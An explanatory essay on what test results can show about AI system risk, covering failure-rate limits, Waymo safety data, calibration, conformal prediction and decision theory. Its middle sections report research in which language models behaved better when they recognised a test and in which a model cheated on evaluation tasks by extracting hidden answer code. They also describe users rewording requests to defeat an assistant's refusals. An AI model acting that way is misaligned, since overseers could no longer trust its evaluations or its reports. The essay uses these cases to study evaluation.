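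Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

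Ten years later, Google's former project has driven almost exactly that distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
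| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The bottom row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The gap is large enough to be convincing. For deaths alone, Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would have been enough only if there had been no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the rate were similar to that of human drivers.

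These are the company's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has independently studied an earlier period. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. It could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

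Both studies provide good evidence about injuries in the places where Waymo operates. They don't cover snow, and Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison. Waymo's figures also pool successive versions of the software, so they describe the average of past versions better than the current one. The company made most of these measurements after putting the cars into service, which gave it enough miles of data, whereas Kalra and Paddock had asked what a company could show beforehand.

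Their method also gives the margin of error for the hospital's rate of wrong doses. As a proportion of the rate, it is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of failures. With 30 wrong doses, the margin is 36%, so the true rate is probably between 2 and 4 in 1,000, or between four and eight wrong doses a day. To know the rate to within 20%, the pharmacists would have to find about 96 wrong doses. They will have to read more replies to find that many as the assistant improves.

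### Evidence from before the test

The 3/n limit ignores anything known about the system before testing. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues objected that any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in a car's safety before it drives anywhere. On this view, the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

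Suppose, for example, that before testing, the pharmacists believe there is a 90% chance that the assistant approves a dangerous combination once in a million answers, and a 10% chance that it does so once in 5,000. The chance of seeing no such approval in 10,000 tests is 99% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. If the assistant passes all 10,000 tests, the pharmacists' confidence in the lower rate should rise from 90% to 98.5%.

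This is a much better result than a ceiling of 3 in 10,000, but it comes largely from the original 90%. A car manufacturer can support such a figure with engineering analysis and the record of earlier models, but the hospital has less evidence because it has no blueprint of its language model. The contributor still thought the simpler calculation was a useful check, because people continue to claim high levels of safety on far too little evidence.

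### Use that differs from the test

The 3/n limit applies only if the tests are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software. They wrote that a program's reliability is measured in one environment, and that no method existed for converting the result into a figure for another.

The problem is worse for machine learning, because engineers have no written rules from which to predict how the system will handle an unfamiliar case. Many of these systems also work in surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance (Rueß and Burton, 2022, *Safe AI*), and these surroundings may change after the design is finished. A difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use is called distribution shift.

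The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American health-records company, developed it with data from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and supplied it to hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the program on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They compared its scores with a separate determination of which patients had developed sepsis.

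A common measure for such programs is the probability that a patient who develops the condition gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays.

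Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the program before relying on it. The health news site STAT reported that the company released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Part of the original gap probably came from a different definition of sepsis, so the case does not show the effect of new patients alone. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have been misled, and it could have found this out by testing the program on its own records.

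A large test can also include too few questions of a kind that later becomes common. Suppose that only 200 of the pharmacists' 10,000 questions concerned children, and that all 200 answers were safe. The limit for this group is then 3/200, or 1.5%. The next year a children's clinic starts recommending the assistant, and parents send it 20,000 such questions. The test is compatible with up to 300 harmful answers to these parents alone, five times the maximum the hospital had calculated for all its patients.

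### Users who search for failures

Some users, unlike patients who ask about two medicines, want a wrong answer. Suppose a patient tries to get the assistant to approve more of a strong painkiller than his doctor prescribed, and that such requests succeeded 1 time in 5,000 in tests. If he rewords the request 20 times and each attempt has the same chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 250. But he can learn from each refusal, so his later attempts will probably be more likely to succeed than his first. Once he succeeds, he can post the wording online, and the success rate among people who copy it may be close to 100%.

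The 3/n limit assumes that the failure probability stays the same from one case to the next. This assumption breaks down when users deliberately look for wordings that make the system fail, and more tests with ordinary questions will not help. Testers can play the part of such users, a practice called red-teaming, or have a computer search for wordings that work. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that automatic searches may find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and may miss others by looking in the wrong place. A search can fail because the system is hard to attack or because the testers' methods are weak, so 500 failed attacks do not establish a limit of 3/500 for attackers in general.

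### Related tests and identical copies

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the pharmacists had written 500 questions and asked a language model to reword each one 20 times. They would still have 10,000 tests, but if the assistant makes the same mistake however a question is worded, they would learn little more from these than from 500 tests. The limit would then be 3/500, and the ceiling would rise from 60 harmful answers a year to about 1,200.

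The assistant's mistakes in use may also be connected. Pharmacists who trained in different places make different errors, but every hospital that uses the same model gets the same ones. A shared cause can therefore produce errors in thousands of separate conversations, just as it can make two safety valves fail at once. An average of 60 harmful answers a year might mean about 60 every year, or it might mean none in nine years out of ten and 600 in the tenth, when a manufacturer gives a new drug a name very like an old one. In the second case, a test in most years would find no harmful answers, and its result would not be a reliable guide to the tenth year.

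### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a valve, some language models may behave differently when someone is watching. In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information a user would want. After training, the models took far fewer covert actions in tests.

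The trained models also wrote more often, in their reasoning before an answer, that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased the amount of such reasoning and more common when they reduced it. At least part of the improvement may therefore have been a response to the test.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR 2026). The model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. It also misbehaved quite openly, which METR found reassuring in one respect because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR may become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

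A larger sample does not solve this problem. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a million tests without a failure will tightly bound its failure rate in tests but not in use. It helps to check ordinary use instead, as the hospital's pharmacists did in the original trial when they read the assistant's replies to real patients. Nothing in a patient's message could indicate that a pharmacist would later check the reply.

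### Disputed scores

All these calculations take it for granted that testers can tell a failure from a success. METR's evaluation shows how much can depend on this. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes on half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

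| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The choice of scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and the 95% interval around any single estimate does not account for that choice. Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to use the model for honest work should count it as failure, but someone who fears what the model could do if it ignored its instructions may not want to.

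Counting car crashes raises the same difficulty, although it looks much easier. The insurance institute's researchers had to decide which of 736 reported crashes a reasonable driver would have told the police about, and they included only 22%. The hospital's pharmacists would have to decide whether the answer "this is usually fine, but ask your doctor" counts as approving a dangerous drug combination.

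Pharmacists may also overlook harmful answers. If they notice only 80% of them, finding none in 10,000 answers gives a limit of 3/(0.8 × 10,000). This raises the annual limit from 60 harmful answers to 75. The hospital can measure the share they notice by planting known harmful answers, as it would to test its automatic checkers.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Developers face the hospital's sample-size problem on a much larger scale. They typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users may then send it billions a day. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, tried to get more information from each test query so that they could forecast failures across many more queries than they had tested.

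A language model can give different answers to the same query. A tester who asks once and gets a safe answer will record a pass, but if she asks 1,000 times and gets two harmful answers, she can estimate that the chance of a harmful answer is about 1 in 500. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Many queries that the model nearly always refuses still have a small elicitation probability. The queries with the highest probabilities matter most, because they are the most likely to produce the first failure.

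The next step is to see how the highest value grows as the number of queries increases. The table gives an invented example, in which the tester measures the first two rows and forecasts the others:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Written as powers of ten, the probabilities have exponents of −6, −4, −2.7 and −1.8. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third. Jones and colleagues found that real values often follow a pattern of this type. In their notation, each elicitation probability *p* has a score ψ, and the score that only 1 query in *n* exceeds lies on a straight line when they plot it against the logarithm of *n*:

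ψ = −ln(−ln p), and ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They calculate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three forms, and one of these gives the straight line.

Their main experiment concerned instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability from a small part of each set and checked the forecast against the rest. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating thousands of answers. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the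 true value 86% of the time.

Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of these forecasts were that close. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the values instead of just the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

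Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

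The method gives more information than the 3/n limit because it uses near misses. Two models may both pass 1,000 tests, but if one has several queries with a 1 in 50 chance of harm and the other has none above 1 in a million, the first is much more likely to fail soon. The hospital could apply the method by asking the assistant 1,000 questions about medicines, 500 times each. No pharmacist could read all 500,000 answers, so an automatic checker would have to assess them, and its errors would affect the forecast.

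The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the range of the test, though it is drawn from only ten queries. It also assumes that the queries in use resemble those in the test, and that the people who send them do not adapt to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues deliberately met the last two conditions in their experiments, but they say that real adversaries may adapt. They checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, because generating the billions of queries needed to check larger ones would cost too much.

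### When a test supports a risk figure

Wrong doses at the hospital are a risk in the full sense, because the pharmacists sampled replies to real patients, found enough mistakes to estimate a rate, and could agree on what a wrong dose was. Waymo's injury figures meet the same standard on the streets where its cars already drive, but its death figures do not yet.

The clean test on combinations of medicines gives less information, because it only narrows the probability of a harmful answer to between 0 and 3 in 10,000. This is a fairly mild form of uncertainty, and the hospital may still be able to decide whether to keep the function. If it would withdraw the function only at 100 harmful answers a year, the upper limit of 60 a year is low enough. If it would withdraw the function at five, the pharmacists need more tests or other evidence.

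The hospital can't calculate this interval where the assumptions fail, such as when patients coax the assistant into approving extra painkillers or a new model replaces the one it tested. More tests of the same kind would lower the calculated limit without making it more relevant. The hospital would do better to use the same hours to test the assistant on questions from the children's clinic, have people try to defeat it, or check a fresh sample of replies after each update.

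Testers should therefore report a figure together with the conditions of the test. The hospital could write that the version it tested in March approved no dangerous combination in 10,000 questions from adult patients, as judged by two pharmacists, so the rate for such questions is probably below 3 in 10,000. A reader could then see that the figure does not cover children or the version installed in June, and that the pharmacists looked for only one kind of mistake.

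## What a model's own confidence figures cover

Testers estimate a system's failure rate by counting its failures. Many machine learning systems also attach a confidence figure to each answer, which looks like an easy substitute for a test. Suppose the hospital adds a feature to its assistant that identifies loose tablets from patients' photographs. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories) picks the medicine from the 500 that the hospital dispenses. For one photograph, it outputs "warfarin 3 mg: 0.99".

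### How a classifier arrives at 0.99

The classifier first calculates a score *z* for every medicine on the list. A formula called softmax then turns the *K* scores into shares:

share of medicine k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

With only three medicines and scores of 6, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. They add up to one because the formula divides each term by the total. A tablet that is not on the list therefore gets no share.

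The output depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of 1, −4 and −5 also give 0.991 for the first medicine. If a patient photographs a herbal tablet that resembles nothing on the list but is slightly closer to warfarin than to the others, the output for warfarin may still be 0.99. The developer can add a category for "none of these", but the classifier will learn it only from the unlisted tablets that somebody thought to photograph.

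### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence figures match how often it is right. Among photographs for which it outputs about 0.99, 99% should show the medicine it names. Pharmacists can check this by collecting 1,000 such photographs and identifying the tablets themselves. If the classifier named the right medicine in only 950, it is overconfident, and the developer can have the program display 0.95 instead of 0.99.

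A confidence figure can be calibrated on average and still be too high for some groups of cases. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 tablets are in good condition and the classifier gets 99.9% of them right, while the other 100 are scuffed and it gets 91% of those right. Overall it is right about 99% of the time, so the 0.99 is calibrated. But a patient with a scuffed tablet also sees 0.99, when the chance of a wrong answer is 9%.

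The pharmacists could calibrate the two groups separately if they thought to distinguish them. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out that anyone who calculates calibration has to choose a reference class, the set of cases to count. Knight's measured probabilities depended on the same choice.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

A weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may give 20% as her best estimate while having too little data to trust it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses this example to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as the forecaster's 50%, comes from randomness in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty, such as her doubt about the 20%, comes from not knowing which model is best, and more data can in principle reduce it. Machine learning researchers took the distinction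 from risk analysis and reliability engineering.

A single classifier's output expresses only the first kind of uncertainty. It gives a probability for each medicine but, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) puts it, "pretends full certainty" about those probabilities. To estimate the second kind, developers often train an ensemble, a group of models that differ in features such as their random starting values, and measure how much the models disagree.

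The usual measure is entropy, which expresses the unpredictability of an outcome in bits. For a choice between two medicines, where one has probability *p*, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and 0 when either medicine is certain. For an ensemble, the entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

total = average entropy of the members (aleatoric) + disagreement between them (epistemic)

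The disagreement term is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member: how much learning which member was right would help in predicting the outcome. In practice, one calculates it by subtracting the average entropy from the total. Here are two ensembles whose predictions both average 0.5:

| Members' probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
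| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

A model that identifies tablets from photographs may be unsure between two medicines because they look identical from the front, or because the developer had few photographs of either. A patient who sees only the average confidence figure could not tell which. In the first case, more training photographs would not help, and the hospital should ask for a picture of the back of the tablet. In the second, it should collect more photographs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar division for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request, but if it lacks a fact, it should look it up or leave the decision to someone else.

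### When the members agree and are wrong

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same data, so they can share errors, just as the hospital's two automatic checkers can. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) demonstrate this with artificial data in the position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. In one region, the true curve was hard to learn but the observations had almost no noise. The ensemble's average prediction missed the curve, yet the members largely agreed with each other. The formulas counted the errors as noise, giving a high aleatoric figure and a low epistemic one. Someone relying on these figures would have concluded that the errors were unavoidable, when a better model could have removed them.

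More data may not help either, if it is the wrong data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, imagines a hidden coin toss that determines the right answer in one place, B. All the training examples come from another place, A, where the answers are unrelated to the toss. The entropy formula classifies one full bit of uncertainty about B as epistemic, because knowing the result of the toss would remove it. But that uncertainty would be just as large after a million more examples from A, even though one example from B would be enough to remove it.

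The hospital was in a similar position when parents from the children's clinic began to use its assistant, since it would have learned little about children from more questions by adults. Young proves that with some training methods, the disagreement between an ensemble's members shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty remains. With other methods, the disagreement mainly reflects the random starting values. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a model's answer is sound, though high disagreement is a useful warning.

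### Conformal prediction

Another approach replaces the single answer with a list that is long enough to include the right answer most of the time. To get lists that are right 95% of the time, the hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Pharmacists identify the tablets in 999 photographs that the developer did not use for training.
2. For each photograph, they subtract the classifier's output for the correct medicine from one. The result is high when the classifier gave the correct medicine a low share.
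3. They sort the 999 results and take the 950th smallest as a cutoff. Suppose it is 0.93.
4. For each new photograph, the program lists every medicine with an output of at least 0.07.

If the new photograph is of the same kind as the others, its own result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls in the first 950 places 95% of the time, and then the correct medicine is on the list. In general, with *n* photographs and a permitted miss rate α, the cutoff is the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

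P(correct answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though the lists will be longer. It requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 photographs is equally probable, so nothing sets the new one apart. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also an average, so the lists may be right 97% of the time for tablets in good condition and much less often for scuffed ones.

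If a tablet is not among the program's possible answers, the list it returns can never include that tablet. Suppose the 999 photographs showed only medicines that the hospital dispenses, but 4% of the photographs that patients send show something else. Even if nothing else changes, 95% coverage of the remaining 96% is only about 91% coverage overall. The program may return an empty list for some of these other tablets, which would be a useful warning. But for the herbal tablet with an output of 0.99, it would return warfarin alone.

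### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also add an out-of-distribution detector, which warns when an input does not resemble the training data. The detector gives each input a score, often based on ensemble disagreement, and flags those above a threshold. Suppose patients send 1,000 photographs, 20 of which show unlisted tablets, and the detector flags 60% of those 20 and 5% of the rest. A pharmacist would have 61 photographs to check, 49 of them false alarms, and eight unlisted tablets would go unflagged. A lower threshold would flag more of the unlisted tablets but cause more false alarms.

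Hofman and colleagues tested how well such scores work by training models on a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, then mixing in pictures from three other collections. They evaluated the scores the way researchers had evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model, here using the probability that an unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a familiar one. The entropy-based disagreement measure achieved between 0.83 and 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. That is good enough to help a pharmacist decide which photographs to check first, but it doesn't guarantee that every unfamiliar one will be caught.

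Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the ideal score is the ratio of an input's probability among unfamiliar cases to its probability among familiar ones. This ratio does not depend on whether the classifier's answer is right. If a manufacturer doubles the strength of a tablet without changing its appearance, a photograph of the new tablet will look entirely familiar and the classifier's answer will be wrong. A photograph of a tablet on a brightly patterned tablecloth may look unfamiliar even though the classifier identifies the tablet correctly.

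### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

Several researchers doubt that the aleatoric and epistemic labels are clear enough to be useful. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought on what the labels mean, some of which contradict each other. For example, suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one that assigns an event a probability of 1 and one that assigns it 0. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by how much the models disagree. It is close to zero if it is defined by how many models are still possible, because only two are left.

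Whether uncertainty is reducible can also depend on what information a program can get. When two tablets look the same from the front, uncertainty about which tablet it is is irreducible for a program that receives one photograph, but reducible for one that can ask for a second. Kirchhof and colleagues think this makes the distinction unsuitable for chatbots, which can always ask another question. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty put inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 (1 would mean an identical order).

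Paplhám and colleagues respond that a high correlation between the estimates does not show that they have failed, because the true quantities will also be correlated if a model makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous inputs. But their comparison of 14 methods gives users a different reason for caution. Some methods that did best at one task, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, did worst at another, such as finding the cases where a better model would improve the result.

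Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many things, including the uncertainty in a model's answer, the amount by which more data would reduce it, the scatter in the data and the model's accuracy. They treat the terms of the entropy formula as estimates of what would happen with unlimited data, and show that these estimates can be far off when data are scarce. They propose starting with the decision to be made and the consequences of getting it wrong, and deriving a measure of uncertainty from those.

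In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) take up this idea but use it to defend the existing measures. They show that many of these measures follow from different choices about how to penalise errors, so two measures can differ without either being wrong. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms are still useful in training, especially for choosing which examples to label next.

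Much of the disagreement disappears once someone specifies a decision. To choose which photographs to pass to a pharmacist, the hospital should rank them by total uncertainty, since a wrong answer does the same harm whatever caused it. Hofman and colleagues prove a result to this effect. For choosing which photographs to add to the training set, an epistemic measure is more useful.

### What a language model's stated confidence is worth

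The hospital's assistant has no fixed list of answers, except in its new photograph feature. Its language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, but these probabilities depend partly on phrasing, and there are many ways to phrase the same answer. Developers can instead ask a question several times and count how often the answers agree, or tell the model to write how sure it is.

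If the assistant writes that it is 95% sure, that figure is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it is not guaranteed to match how often the assistant is right. The hospital can check this by having pharmacists review answers that include the figure. If they read 400 and find 340 correct, then "95% sure" means about 85%, give or take 3.5 percentage points, for that version of the assistant and that mix of questions. Until someone has done this, patients would be better off without the figure, because a high one may discourage them from asking a pharmacist. Kirchhof and colleagues cite reports of users who trusted answers blindly when the stated certainty was high enough.

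They would rather have a model explain which answers are possible, why it cannot choose between them and what information would let it choose. This would be more useful to a patient than a number, though a program that has to decide when to call a pharmacist still needs a number. An explanation can also mislead, since the model may repeat a list of possibilities that was common in its training text and has little to do with how it reached the answer.

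Users also leave things out. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous. For example, the release date of the first Harry Potter film depends on the country. In another study they cite, the best model tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, recognised ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing would have given 50%. That model is long out of date, and newer ones may do much better. But more knowledge alone will not solve the problem, because only the user knows the missing information. When a patient asks about two medicines and does not mention a herbal remedy, the assistant's 95% confidence can only refer to the two medicines. The assistant would help more by asking what else the patient takes.

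A model's stated confidence is harder to interpret when the model acts as an agent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* identifies at least three sources of uncertainty that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not fully capture, and notes that agents working together pass uncertainty to one another. Small chances of error also accumulate over a task. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance of going right, given that the earlier steps did, the whole task has only about a 90% chance. A hospital that let an agent reorder prescriptions would need to compare the agent's stated confidence with the outcomes of completed orders, not of single steps.

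### Which of the three conditions each figure describes

| Figure | What it can tell an assessor | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Output or stated confidence, checked against similar cases | How often such answers are wrong | Risk |
| Conformal list | The highest average rate at which lists omit the right answer, if exchangeability holds | Risk |
| Ensemble disagreement | The models' probabilities are poorly supported | Uncertainty |
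| Warning of an unfamiliar input | Error rates from earlier cases may not apply | Uncertainty |
| Stated confidence that nobody has checked | Very little | Uncertainty |

The first two rows give the probability of a wrong answer, not the probability of harm. A 1% error rate matters much more if the classifier confuses two strengths of warfarin than if it confuses two brands of vitamin C.

None of these figures measures ignorance, despite the name "epistemic uncertainty". In a classifier, epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the right answer to the question its developer set. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* describes it as uncertainty about quantities "inside the frame". Rueß and Burton use a separate term, "ontological" uncertainty, for gaps in a system's specification that arise because nobody knew, or could have known, some of the conditions the system would meet.

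The herbal tablet is a case of uncertainty. It is not on the classifier's list of medicines, but the hospital's list of harms covers it because the pharmacists know that patients may photograph such things. The printouts taped inside medicine cupboards were a case of ignorance, and even perfectly calibrated confidence figures would not have revealed them, because the answers were right.

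## Known effects with unknown likelihood

The hospital's pharmacists know how a herbal remedy can harm a patient who starts a new prescription, but they have no record of how often it does. One influential view holds that they still have a probability for this harm, which their choices would reveal. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, argued for it in 1926, and the American statistician Leonard Savage gave it its best-known form in 1954. If this view were right, uncertainty would not be separate from risk, and an assessor could treat every harm on her list as a risk.

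### The betting argument

Ramsey took probabilities to be degrees of belief, and measured them by what people are prepared to do. In a simplified version of his method, someone offers a pharmacist a choice of two bets. One pays £100 if the hospital admits more than ten patients next year because of a herbal remedy. The other pays £100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She prefers the bet on admissions if 10 of the balls are red, and the bet on the urn if 40 are. If 25 are red, she doesn't mind which bet she gets, so her probability for more than ten admissions is 25%.

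Her probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if admissions exceed ten, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if they do not. A bookmaker can sell her both for £1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she is certain to lose 20p. If she would instead sell each ticket for 40p, the bookmaker could buy both for 80p and collect £1. She avoids a certain loss only if her two prices add up to £1, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one.

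Savage made his argument without a bookmaker. He listed conditions that he thought any rational person's preferences should meet, then proved that someone whose preferences meet them chooses as if she assigned a probability to every event and a value to every outcome, and picked the option with the highest expected value. One condition, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same result in some circumstance, that result should not affect the choice between them.

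These arguments show only that a person's probabilities should be consistent, which is a fairly weak requirement. A pharmacist who assigns a probability of 25% and a colleague who assigns 2% can both be consistent, though neither has any records to go on. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on severe uncertainty, quote the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes counted the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time as uncertain, but not roulette. He wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." A follower of Ramsey could reply that copper traders still have to set a price. Keynes could answer that a price shows what a trader will do, but not whether she has good evidence.

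### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, challenged Savage's conditions in 1961. He described an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player draws one ball and can choose between bets A and B, and then between C and D:

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
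|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People typically prefer A to B and D to C, because they know their chances with A and D. But on Savage's theory, the two preferences contradict each other:

A over B: P(red) > P(black)

D over C: P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red)

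No probability for black satisfies both lines. Changing the prize makes no difference, since every bet pays either the prize or nothing. The preferences also break the sure-thing principle, because C and D are A and B with an extra $100 for a yellow ball.

Savage's defenders regard the common preferences as a mistake that people should correct once someone points it out. Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices even then.

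Howard Raiffa, co-author of the 1957 textbook on decisions, offered a better defence. Suppose a player tosses a coin and takes bet A if it lands heads and bet D if it lands tails. Whatever colour she then draws, exactly one of the two bets wins, so her chance of winning is one half. If she instead takes B on heads and C on tails, her chance is also one half for every colour. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C ought to prefer the first arrangement, yet both give the same chance of winning.

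A critic can answer that the coin removes what people dislike. B does badly if there are few black balls and C does badly if there are few yellow ones, so a player who mixes them has insured herself. The hospital usually can't do this, because nobody will pay it a matching sum if its assistant turns out to be dangerous.

Other explanations of people's choices in the urn experiment concern psychology more than rationality. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that people valued a bet with unknown odds less than one with known odds only when they could compare the two. Players may also suspect that whoever filled the urn rigged it against them. Such suspicion may be sensible when a hospital buys software, because the supplier knows more about the product and chooses which results to publish.

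### When a single probability is good enough

Hansson takes a position between the two sides. He regards treating a probability as known as a simplification, though sometimes a good one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that probabilities based on little evidence are "much more in need of continuous updating".

The hospital's rate of 3 wrong doses in 1,000 is based on 10,000 replies. If pharmacists check another 1,000 replies and find six wrong doses, twice the expected number, the overall rate will rise only to about 3.3 in 1,000. But the pharmacist who put the chance of more than ten herbal admissions at 25% might raise that estimate to 60% after a month of asking patients what they take.

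Many followers of Ramsey accept this. They say that probabilities can have more or less evidence behind them, and that a sharp line between risk and uncertainty adds nothing. They still disagree with their opponents about how to use a poorly supported probability. They think it should count in a decision exactly as a well-supported one does, although it gives people more reason to look for evidence before deciding. Their opponents think weak support should also affect the choice itself.

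### Probability intervals

An assessor who doesn't trust a single figure can give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI model that may produce inaccurate information. An evaluator could put the chance of an error between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%. She would mean that an error is at least as likely as two heads in two tosses of a coin, and at most as likely as heads in one toss.

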